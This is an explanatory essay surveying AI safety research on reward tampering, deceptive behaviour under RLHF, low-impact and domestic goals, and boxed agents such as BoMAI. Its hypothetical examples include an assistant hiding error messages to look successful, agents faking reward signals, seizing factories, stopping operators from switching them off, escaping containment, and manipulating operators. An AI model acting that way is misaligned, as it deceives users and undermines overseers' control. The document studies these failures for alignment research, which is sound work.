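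In this example, the agent values accurate observations because they help it choose well. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent in a world without randomness would no longer need these observations once it had learned the correct model. He also says that his evidence is two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

### What the model-based remedy leaves open

A designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests defining it with descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of the model. For example, the utility could be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with photographs and an address to identify him. The description might match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching method exists, so his proposal doesn't solve the problem of connecting human concepts to an AI's model.

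Hibbard's remedy also needs an accurate model, so it does not prevent failures caused by an inaccurate one. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard describes such failures as serious and much simpler than self-delusion.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* raises a problem that remains even if the agent's model is perfect. Suppose people label situations as bridge-building or not, and the agent learns which states of its model fit the labels. The rule "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building" fits the training data at least as well as the intended rule, and better if the labellers made mistakes. More labelled examples can't eliminate this rule, because it will fit them too. One commenter on the essay worried that an agent that learned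 this rule might create stimuli designed to make people apply the label.

The essay suggests asking people about invented situations, including worlds where bridges exist but nobody is labelling anything. Only the intended rule, not the rule about labels, would count these as bridge-building. But people would need to understand the situations in the AI's model well enough to judge them, and the essay acknowledges that explaining the model to them is itself a difficult problem.

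Tampering can also return if the utility function depends on what people want. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems should learn human values statistically because people can't adequately describe their values with rules. But an agent that satisfies people's current values could make its task easier by changing those people. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator. His remedy is to evaluate outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another time.

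Even if Hibbard's remedy worked, it would no longer restrict the objective to sensor data. An agent that values John Smith's health has reason to act wherever something affects his health, whether or not a sensor reports the result. The remedy therefore reduces the incentive to tamper by giving the agent an objective over world states, which may also give it wider ambitions. A designer who wanted both less tampering and narrower ambitions would have to limit the region or period that the objective covers.

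### The apricot on the plate

Yudkowsky's version of the problem concerns what an AI learns during training. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes designers who want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI sees the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. This works as long as the reward arrives exactly when there is a real apricot. It may fail if the AI can make convincing fake apricots, take over the button, change what the button does or control the incoming signal directly.

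The article turns this into a toy problem. The variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. S is the camera's image, A is the AI's action and R is the reward. During early training, the designers limit A to a narrow range. Within that range, E₁ to Eₘ can change, the rest stay at zero, and R always equals E₁. When the designers remove the limit, the AI can also change the remaining variables. Some of these changes produce a reward without an apricot, and are easier to make than putting an apricot on the plate.

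The article predicts that an AI trained with standard methods would first learn to produce apricots and later switch to the easier method. It therefore concludes that neither a reward button nor any other goal or training signal computed in a simple way from what the AI receives is a scalable way to align very capable AIs. A method is scalable if the AI uses new abilities to pursue the intended goal more effectively, but with the button, new abilities break the connection between the reward and the apricot.

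The conclusion follows easily for an agent that maximises R by definition. For a trained system, it depends on which goal training produces, and early training can't determine which one because R and E₁ are identical during that period. However, if training continues after the limit is removed, it will reinforce any fake that earns a reward. According to the article, nobody had tested the toy problem.

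It describes two approaches. The first is to identify the latent cause of the AI's sense data. Designers could start by assuming the environment is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. They would then look for an algorithm that picks out E₁ while the AI is passive and keeps pursuing E₁ once the AI can interfere with its own camera and reward.

The second approach is to teach the AI not to tamper. The designers repeatedly expand what the AI can do, each time making a new kind of fake possible. At first, the AI receives an extra signal, Q, that indicates when it has obtained a reward by faking. The designers then switch Q off and see whether the AI avoids new kinds of fakes. For this to be a fair test, the AI must get better at producing apricots as its abilities grow, since otherwise the designers could pass the test by stopping it from learning. It must also eventually be able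 to interfere with every signal, including Q and the camera. If one camera reading always remained reliable, an AI that cared only about that reading would appear to have solved the problem.

Yudkowsky thought the second approach was easier to try with existing software, but he expected the first to produce a more robust goal. If a stranger started interfering with the reward button, an AI that had learned to care about apricots would still have a reason to produce them, but one that had learned only to avoid tampering might follow the false signal, since it wasn't the one interfering.

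### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the apricot problem, a convincing fake can fool the judge even if nothing interferes with the button. A similar problem can arise in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system learns to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. If people see only part of what the system did, training rewards behaviour that looks good in that part.

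*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses RLHF in a model where the system sees the full world state but the human evaluator sees only observations. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer whichever example of behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF therefore favours behaviour that maximises average value as the evaluator sees it, rather than average true value.

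Lang and colleagues defined two ways this can go wrong, both relative to a system that maximises J. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the trained system's behaviour by more on average, and the behaviour looks better overall. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the trained system's behaviour by less, but the behaviour's true value is lower because the system wastes effort on showing that it has done well.

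They proved that at least one of these must occur if three conditions hold. The world state determines exactly what the evaluator sees, although different states can look the same. The trained system maximises J_obs but not J, and the system it is compared with maximises J but not J_obs. The proof uses the fact that J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained system has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so this difference must be larger for it, which requires a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

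The main example is an assistant that installs graphics software while a user reads a log. The user can tell from the log when the installation succeeds. But the assistant can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the software, the user has to guess whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0.

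| What the assistant does | True value: 50% chance of success | As judged: user thinks hidden failure 50% likely | True value: 10% chance of success | As judged: user thinks hidden failure 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.26 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the assistant should install openly, but hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation, looks better to the user. This happens even though the user considers a hidden failure worse than a visible one. When the chance is only 10%, the assistant should not try at all. But the suspicious user would take a silent log as a sign of a hidden failure, so an open attempt looks best, which leads to overjustification. Making the user more suspicious can therefore stop the assistant from hiding errors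 but still leave it doing the wrong thing.

Lang and colleagues found both failures in small experiments with simulated evaluators. In the graphics-software example, the trained system switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted. In a second example, where the assistant could produce an unnecessarily long log, the results matched the theory in all but four cases. These experiments confirm the theory in a simplified setting, but they don't show how often the problem occurs with real evaluators.

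One possible remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the training method. In four test cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, this led to the best choice in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. The fourth case shows why knowing the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the user's comparisons can't show how much they value each case separately. A learning system could wrongly conclude that the user likes successful installations far more when the assistant was set to hide errors.

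The analysis also assumes that the agent can't directly choose what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption, in which an AI manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. They leave this case for later work, although it resembles the delusion box more closely than a missing line in a log does.

Later research has developed parts of this analysis. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, rather than on the full record. This would stop the model from attributing the evaluator's preferences to details the evaluator never saw, and could in theory let it apply what it learned to fuller records. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language-model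 agents by adding a monitor that checks the full record for deception.

In Lang and colleagues' setting, what matters to the user happens during the interaction, even if the user can't see all of it. *RLHS* (2025) examines what users do afterwards and how well it turns out for them. A person may rate advice highly and regret following it a month later. Showing them a fuller record of what the assistant did wouldn't solve this problem, because the consequences haven't happened yet when they give their rating.

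## Agents given a small task in one place

An agent restricted by region gains nothing directly from forging its sensor readings, because its objective depends on the actual state of a few nearby things. For example, a robot's objective might depend only on the actual temperature of one bedroom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this general approach *domesticity* in *Superintelligence* (2014).

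### Bostrom's case for modest aims

Bostrom's book is about AI systems far more capable than people. Domesticity is one method it describes for shaping such a system's goals. Designers would give the AI final goals that limit "the scope of its ambitions and activities", so that it would act on a small scale, in a narrow setting and in only a few ways.

He mainly argues that a domestic goal may be easier to write because it has to cover only one kind of situation, whereas a goal for acting well in the world at large has to settle every trade-off in every situation. His example is an *oracle*, an AI that answers questions. An oracle told only to be as accurate as possible would be unsafe. If asked about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, it might turn the Solar System into computers to find the answer. It would also have reason to make people ask easier questions. A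 domestic oracle would instead aim to answer correctly and otherwise change the world as little as possible. Its designers could also give it a single question, a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps.

A modest aim also leaves an agent with little to gain from rebelling. Bostrom imagines an AI that values secret strings of numbers, which its operators hand out one at a time. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. The risk of losing the next string is less than 1% if the AI cooperates and at least 2% if it rebels. If losing one string means losing all of them, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and rebellion is worth at most 0.98. The AI therefore cooperates, even if a successful rebellion would get it every string in existence. An AI whose utility rose in proportion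 to the number of strings might rebel.

However, the margin is small, and Bostrom points out that the AI may not trust its operators to keep rewarding it. If it thought there was a 3% chance that they would change their minds or become unable to reward it, rebelling at a 2% risk would be the better choice. He also warns that a domestic goal relies on terms such as "impact" and "designated resources", which the AI might come to see as confused once it understood physics better than we do.

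### The over-verification problem

The main objection to small tasks appears earlier in the same book. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't rule out a miscount, so making more would slightly raise its chance of success. If the goal is exactly one million, making extra paperclips would miss the target, but the AI can still recount and reinspect the ones it has, and build more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 makes the target easier to hit, but the AI can never be completely certain that it has hit it.

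Some invented numbers illustrate this over-verification problem. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the AI is already 99.9% sure it has made exactly a million paperclips. Each recount would catch and correct 90% of any remaining errors.

| Recounts | Probability of success | Gain from the latest recount | Expected utility if each recount costs 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | – | 0.999 |
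| 1 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.99959 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | 0.999399 |

If recounting has no downside for the AI, every row is better than the one above it, so the AI never reaches a row where it should stop. The gains soon become tiny, but the AI has no other use for its time, and an agent that maximises expected utility will pursue any gain greater than zero. Once recounting has caught almost every ordinary mistake, most of the remaining risk may come from faulty memory or reasoning, and the AI then has a reason to acquire more hardware.

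A goal about one room leads to the same result. The bedroom could go cold because of a burst gas main, a power cut, a burglar or a person who switches the robot off, and most of these causes lie outside the room. The robot has reason to guard the gas main even though it doesn't value the main for its own sake. Narrowing the goal to a small region therefore doesn't limit how far away threats to it can be. Collman's thermostat that required near-certainty had the same problem.

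### Costs and thresholds

In the last column of the table, the AI loses 0.0002 for each recount. The first recount is worth doing because it gains 0.0009, but the second would gain only 0.00009, so the AI stops after one.

This works as long as drastic plans also take the AI a lot of effort. Suppose that after one recount it finds a way to take over the computers of a nearby factory. Doing so would remove 90% of the remaining risk, which is again a gain of 0.00009, and the effort would subtract only 0.00005, so the AI takes over the factory. Only the AI's own effort counts against a plan, and sending a few commands over a network may take very little effort but do a lot of damage to other people. The AI might also build a second machine to do the work, if that machine's effort didn't count.

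A success threshold is another way to remove the AI's reason to continue. Bostrom considers an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with at least a 95% chance of success. With a 99.9% chance of success, such an AI has no need to recount anything. But the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI chooses. Turning the galaxy into inspection equipment also has more than a 95% chance of success, and Bostrom notes that the AI might think first of the plan that maximises that chance. People would first think of building one factory, but there is no guarantee that an AI would.

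The two ideas work better together. An AI that chose the least-effort plan among those above 95% would make one batch of paperclips and stop. It would take over the factory only if that were the easiest way to reach 95%, which could happen if the designers measured effort badly.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the behaviour that such designs are meant to produce. An agent asked to paint one car pink paints one car and stops, because nothing drives it to pursue tiny further improvements in its score. It is hard to specify a decision rule that has this property.

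### Other replies to the objection

A deadline helps by removing the AI's reason to keep checking its work. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. "As soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, since an AI that has finished quickly can still keep checking forever whether it really finished. But as with any short horizon, a fast enough AI could still take over the factory before midnight.

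A repeated task may also discourage drastic measures. Suppose the AI has to make a million paperclips every year, and after many recounts it puts the chance of a mistake this year at one in a billion. Seizing the factory to reduce that chance further might provoke people to shut the AI down, which would ruin every later year. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a shutdown would outweigh the gain. But this argument depends on people being able to resist. They would be less able to stop a much more powerful AI, and an AI that expected to become more powerful could wait until then to seize the factory.

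*Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that take few resources to fulfil as other ways to make large investments of resources unattractive. An agent that dislikes risk may avoid a dangerous takeover, but it may also use more resources than other agents would to remove the last 0.1% of doubt.

Several readers in the group's discussion thought the whole problem came from an unrealistic picture of minds. People have many goals, think with limited time and money, and usually settle for an option that is good enough. One reader added that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped calculating. Another replied that natural selection made human minds untidy, but that somebody building a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Both can be right, because the objection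 shows that a small goal isn't enough to make a maximiser safe but doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, also quoted in the notes, argued that fears of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This argument doesn't address the over-verification problem, because the paperclip AI seizes the factory to count paperclips, not because it wants power.

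One reader proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. He argued that an AI that couldn't understand the second half of this instruction couldn't understand the first half either. But "as usual" is harder to define than ten paperclips, because the definition has to cover the rest of the world and not just some pieces of wire.

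### Penalising side effects

Researchers have tried to supply such a definition. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI a utility function of the form

U = u − μR

where u is the value of the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how much that change matters. They put an upper limit on u, so that no success is valuable enough to justify an enormous penalty.

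A low-impact AI differs from an AI with a narrow aim in that its penalty extends to the whole world, even if its task is local. It loses utility if the factory next door departs from the course it would otherwise have taken, while an AI with a narrow aim is indifferent to the factory.

To measure change, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. They imagine that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The designers choose a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

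R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

where V is a combination of values for all these variables, and the maximum is over all such combinations. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Suppose, to simplify, that the only variable is whether the factory's output this month is normal or low. The chance of low output is 1% without the AI and 60% if the AI takes over the factory's computers, so R is 0.59. With μ set to 1, the AI's penalty for the takeover is 0.59 and its gain is 0.00009, so it leaves the factory alone. The formula needs some changes when there are billions of variables, because any exact combination of values is then extremely unlikely with or without the AI. Even the largest difference could therefore be tiny after a major change. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum might work, and adding up the differences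 would be one way to avoid the problem.

They use probabilities because almost any action eventually has large effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by a single vote, so the breakfast changed the election. Nobody could have predicted this, so making the breakfast should count as low impact.

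The next difficulty is getting useful work out of such an AI. The designers could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and reduce it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this safe, because many small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the AI straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting in between, because news that an AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

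They therefore look for ways to exempt the effects that people want. In one example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. The designers compare only worlds in which the chosen stock is the best performer, which would happen by luck one time in a thousand. The AI can then make a good pick without penalty, but it is still penalized for any other change to the world. In another example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each considers only the case where the other is off and the laser would miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits. This arrangement fails if either AI can discover that the other is running.

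If the designers exempt whatever message the AI sends, the penalty no longer discourages it from sending a dangerous one. Armstrong and Levinstein also acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and that an AI able to modify itself might change the part that calculates R.

Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates the aim with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron long after it is full, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. A low-impact broomstick would try to fill the cauldron while affecting everything else as little as possible. The article says critics "mostly shot down" Armstrong's early suggestions, but it still counts them as progress. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews earlier proposals and describes further research needed to make the idea useful for safety.

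Some designers would rather limit a system's abilities than its aims or side effects. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz proposes systems that are very capable in one domain and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs would know a lot of chemistry but couldn't model human psychology well enough to manipulate anyone. It might still aim to check its results forever, but it would have fewer ways to get the resources to do so.

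### A universe in two halves

The over-verification problem is a danger to people because they share a world with the AI. Turner's *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* removes only that condition. In its thought experiment, you live in the left half of a universe and write a utility function for an AI, which then runs in the right half, where there are no people. After that, neither half can affect the other, and neither you nor the AI learns what is happening in the other half until the end of time.

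Turner assumes that the utility of the whole universe, for you and for the AI, is the sum of the utilities of the two halves. If a is the AI's action, its expected utility is

E[U | a] = E[U_left] + E[U_right | a]

The first term doesn't depend on a. Suppose the AI wants paperclips anywhere and expects the left half to contain 100. A plan that makes 1,000 in the right half scores 1,100, and one that makes 900 scores 1,000. If it expected a million paperclips in the left half, both scores would rise by the same amount and the first plan would still score 100 more. An AI that chooses actions for their causal effects therefore has no reason to seek power over you. Turner notes that some other decision theories might lead it to make threats about what it will do in its own half, and sets them aside.

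This AI isn't domestic. It may value the iron in your blood as raw material for paperclips, and it leaves you alone only because it can't reach you. Suppose instead that it cares only about its own half, but a road connects the two. Each half has 100 tonnes of iron, so the AI can double its paperclips by taking yours, even though it is indifferent to what happens on your side. If you might come down the road and switch it off, it also has a reason to stop you. An AI that cares only about its own half is therefore dangerous when it can use what you have or when you can interfere with what it wants. Dividing the universe removes both dangers, which remain if we only narrow the AI's aim.

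Turner criticized how people reason from what Bostrom calls the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the idea that things like resources help with almost any final goal. He thought people moved too quickly from the thesis to the conclusion that a capable AI will hurt us, though whether it does also depends on the environment. His complaint was narrower than Thorstad's in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which challenges the use of the thesis to argue that AI systems will seek power. One reader objected that the thesis survives Turner's thought experiment, since an AI alone in its half would still try to preserve itself, improve its reasoning and gather resources. Turner agreed and edited the essay to make his point clearer.

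Other readers doubted that the stakes were lower. If you care about what happens in the right half, a bad AI there does just as much harm whether or not you can see it. One reader remarked that not caring about the outcome would lower the stakes of any alignment problem. Turner replied that an AI in the right half can't kill you, which most people would consider a large difference. He expected most badly specified goals to leave that half worthless, although he accepted that an AI could simulate people there and make them suffer.

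Success in the right half would also be weak evidence that the AI would be safe at home. One reader suggested testing an AI somewhere remote, such as an asteroid, and bringing it back if it did well. Another asked why good behaviour in an empty region should carry over to Earth, where the AI would meet people and their property for the first time. An AI might also behave well at a distance just to be let in.

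The last objection was that you can't correct the AI in Turner's universe after sending its code, which rules out every method of getting the AI right that relies on people giving feedback on its behaviour. Turner answered that he wasn't recommending his universe as a place to work on alignment. To correct the AI, a designer would have to receive reports of its behaviour, and the AI could then affect people through those reports.

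## An agent confined to a sealed room for one episode

Turner's divided universe protects people by cutting off all contact with the AI, so they can't use anything it produces. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes cutting off contact only while the AI is working. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs in a sealed room with a human operator. By the time its words can leave the room, it has received all the reward it cares about. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the design and proposes two variants.

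BoMAI is a version of AIXI and, like AIXI, cannot be run, because it would have to simulate the entire world. Both agents value the reward they receive as input, but BoMAI counts only reward from the current episode. The design therefore restricts the objective by sensor and by time, and adds a physical barrier. Its main attraction is a proof that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually has no reason to seek power outside the room.

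### The room and the door

Each episode has a fixed number of steps, m. At each step, the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and every remaining step gets a reward of 0 before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator goes back in and starts it, which locks the door again.

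In a made-up example, an episode has 20 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 12 in total. After five steps, the agent finds a way to persuade the operator to leave and install a program that would give the agent full reward in every later episode. This plan would earn 3 in the current episode, and later rewards don't count toward the agent's objective, so it keeps working. An agent whose objective also included the next 100 episodes would choose the takeover, which would earn 2,003 compared with 1,212 for honest work.

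The short horizon wouldn't be enough without the sealed room. If the agent could send messages out during the episode, it might hire someone to seize the reward controls by step 10, then collect full reward for the remaining ten steps.

Cohen and colleagues express the argument as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. The agent's actions affect the state of the room, which determines its observations and rewards. Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes. An action in episode 8 can therefore change the outside world once the door opens, and so affect the rewards in episode 9, but no path leads from that action through the outside world to a reward in episode 8.

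None of this requires the agent to be ignorant. The operator's typed replies contain information about the outside world, and a capable agent would infer that that world exists even if nobody mentioned it. Cohen and colleagues expect that an agent given enough data about cancer would learn to predict the effects of treatments. It could also know exactly how to take over a laboratory and still gain nothing from doing so.

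The room must be sealed extremely well. In the 2021 design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two near-vacuums and two concrete shells, with a metal cage around the outer shell to block electromagnetic signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford this setup. They also consider signals sent by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss them because a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years.

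One commenter on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) objected to relying on any such box, arguing that a superintelligent AI might understand physics better than its designers and find a channel they hadn't thought of. Cohen replied that an argument from known physics can still make escape very improbable. This is a reasonable answer about probabilities, but it makes the proof of the agent's good behaviour depend on an engineering claim that nobody can prove in the same way.

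### Learning a model and asking for help

Like AIXI, BoMAI starts with a large collection of *world-models*, programs that predict observations and rewards from its actions. It gives each model ν a prior weight w(ν), and models that predict its history well then gain weight. AIXI averages over all its models, but BoMAI, like Hibbard's agent, uses only the most probable one. It picks this model at the start of each episode, then chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward for that episode according to the model.

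An agent also has to try unfamiliar actions, or it may never learn which ones work. In the forum discussion, Cohen explained why he didn't let BoMAI choose its own experiments. A sufficiently curious agent might try killing everyone just to check whether this produced reward. BoMAI instead hands entire episodes to a human *mentor*, a different person from the operator, who chooses the actions in its place. The probability that it does so is

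p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the expected information gain, meaning how much the agent expects a mentor's episode to change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor. The constant η determines how readily it asks for help.

### Why the prior penalises memory

The causal diagram describes the real situation, but the agent plans with its model, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the error would be dangerous. The computer stores each reward in its memory. One model predicts the reward the operator enters, while another predicts the number the memory cell will eventually hold. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the history perfectly.

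Under the second model, the agent has a reason to influence the outside world. It could trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that later overwrites the memory cell with a 1. This would earn no reward under the designers' definition, but the agent would be acting on a different one. Additional ordinary episodes wouldn't help it choose between the models, because both would keep predicting the same numbers.

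The designers therefore need a prior that favours the first model. They do this by limiting the memory a model can use. During an episode, a model has only ℓ cells of working memory in which to calculate its predictions. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output any predictions. Its prior weight includes the factor

β^ℓ, with 0 < β < 1

so each extra cell makes the model less probable. With β = 0.5, for example, 20 extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million.

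Limiting memory favours models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Such a model can work out what happened in the room, output the rewards, and update the outside world after the episode ends. A model whose rewards depend on how the operator's later actions affect the memory cell must predict those effects before it can output the reward, so it has to fit part of the outside world into its limited memory. The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states, since the program could otherwise use them as extra memory.

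### What the theorems establish

The first set of results concerns how well the agent performs. They assume that the true environment, μ, is among the agent's models and that the mentor's true policy, πʰ, is among the policies it considers. The prior must also have finite entropy, which means that the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues then prove that

E[Σ pᵢ²] ≤ η × Ent(w) ÷ (w(πʰ) × w(μ)) < ∞

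where pᵢ is the probability of handing episode i to the mentor and Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior. The agent asks for help in proportion to what it expects to learn, and it has only so much to learn, so its requests must become rare.

Mentor episodes needn't stop completely. If pᵢ, the probability that episode i is a mentor episode, were 1/i, the squares would sum to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentor episodes would keep growing, to about 14 in the first million episodes. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once people are satisfied with the agent's performance, which would give up the guarantee of further improvement.

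They also prove that the agent's predictions become accurate both for its own behaviour and for the mentor's. It follows that

lim inf (V_B − V_h) ≥ 0 with probability 1

where V_B is the expected reward in an episode under BoMAI's policy and V_h is the expected reward if the mentor acts throughout. In the long run, then, BoMAI does at least as well as its mentor. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence and expect the agent to do far better than any human, but that expectation isn't part of the theorem.

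The safety result needs another definition. A model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode correspond to something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The operator's typed reward qualifies, but the later contents of the memory cell do not. The *space requirements assumption* then says that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ. "Sufficiently accurate" means that the model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour stay within some small distance ε of the truth for the entire future. From this, Cohen and colleagues prove that

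lim P(from some episode onwards, every chosen model is benign) = 1 as β → 0

The proof shows that the agent's chosen model eventually becomes sufficiently accurate and that, if β is small enough, the model probably ends up using no more memory than μ. By assumption, any accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ, so the agent can't keep choosing such a model.

The theorem doesn't establish when this happens or how small β must be. Reducing β also has a drawback if the true environment needs a lot of memory, because it reduces w(μ), and the bound on the mentor's involvement grows as w(μ) shrinks. In the forum discussion, one commenter pointed out that a strict enough penalty makes the agent useless, a loose one may make it dangerous, and nobody knows how wide the safe range is. Cohen suggested starting with a strict limit and relaxing it slowly until the agent reached human level.

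Another commenter thought the theorem proved less than it seemed to. A bad model loses weight whenever the agent acts on it and the result differs from its prediction, so it can cause trouble only a finite number of times, even without a special prior. But even one successful takeover could be disastrous. Cohen agreed that this was a different route to a similar theorem, and said he had wanted a result that didn't depend on the agent trying dangerous plans and learning from them.

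For the early period, he argues informally that the agent would quickly learn, perhaps from the mentor's episodes, that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible for plans that depend on an early exit. The argument is less reassuring about the memory cell, because a model that predicts the cell's later contents can also include the fact that the operator gives no more reward after the door opens.

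### Is the memory assumption true?

Cohen and colleagues tested a much simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's largest hidden layer, and the environment's size by how many numbers describe its state.

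The networks tended to be wider for environments described by more numbers. The widths were 8 for a pendulum described by three numbers, 64 for a task described by six, and 400 for a walking robot described by 24. But a harder version of the walking task, also described by 24 numbers, used a width of 1,600, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. Programmers often choose a network's width for convenience, so the smallest network on a leaderboard may be larger than necessary.

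Cohen and colleagues present this only as evidence that people can test the assumption. They suggest that a closer test would compare two environments, one of which contains everything in the other and more. Even this test would not establish that the assumption holds for every accurate model, which the theorem requires.

A commenter in the forum discussion raised a possible exception. To predict the rewards, a model has to predict the operator, who is thinking about what will happen after the door opens. Simulating the outside world's future could help the model predict what happens in the room. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* originally used a prior that penalised computing time instead of memory, and the commenter argued that a dangerous model might be no slower than a safe one if both needed this simulation. Cohen replied that the simulation would not be perfectly useful, so a shorter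 calculation would exist. He acknowledged that he had not been able to derive this from a simpler principle.

The objection also applies to the memory version. A model could represent the operator's expectations about the future without representing the future itself, and this would probably take less memory. But the agent's models only have to be approximately right, and a rough simulation of the outside world might serve both purposes. The assumption depends on whether that simulation would take more memory than μ.

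Wei Dai, another commenter, worried about models that contain intelligent beings. A short program might simulate a world in which aliens evolve, learn to predict the operator accurately, and later change their predictions to manipulate BoMAI. Cohen thought a program that only made the predictions would be simpler and faster than one that also planned a betrayal. After Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out a flaw in the draft's prior, Cohen estimated the chance that such beings would dominate the prior at about one in five. He considered this very high and later replaced the prior.

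### What happens after the door opens

The theorem concerns the agent's incentives, but the agent's answers can affect the world even if it doesn't care about the effects. Its reward depends on the operator's judgement, so it has an incentive to be convincing, which leads to correct answers only if the operator can recognise them. Wei Dai thought that with long enough conversations, the best way to earn reward would very probably be some kind of manipulation. The agent might persuade the operator to adopt a worldview in which being generous to the agent seemed right, and the operator might then leave the room and spread these ideas.

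Cohen accepted that manipulation was possible but doubted that it would cause a catastrophe, because the agent wouldn't be selecting ideas for their effects outside the room. He compared it to the first nuclear reaction, when people rightly asked whether the unprecedented heat would ignite the atmosphere. He argued that if an operator came out hypnotised, the designers could change the set-up and try again, for example by having a second person watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of manipulation. Wei Dai replied that each new attempt would be another chance to hit on manipulation that did lasting damage.

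Cohen's reply is most convincing about the risk of extinction, which would be a surprising side effect of trying to please one person, and less convincing about the risk of bad advice. An agent indifferent to the outside world has no reason to cause a disaster there, but it also has no reason to mention that the drug it proposes will poison the water supply.

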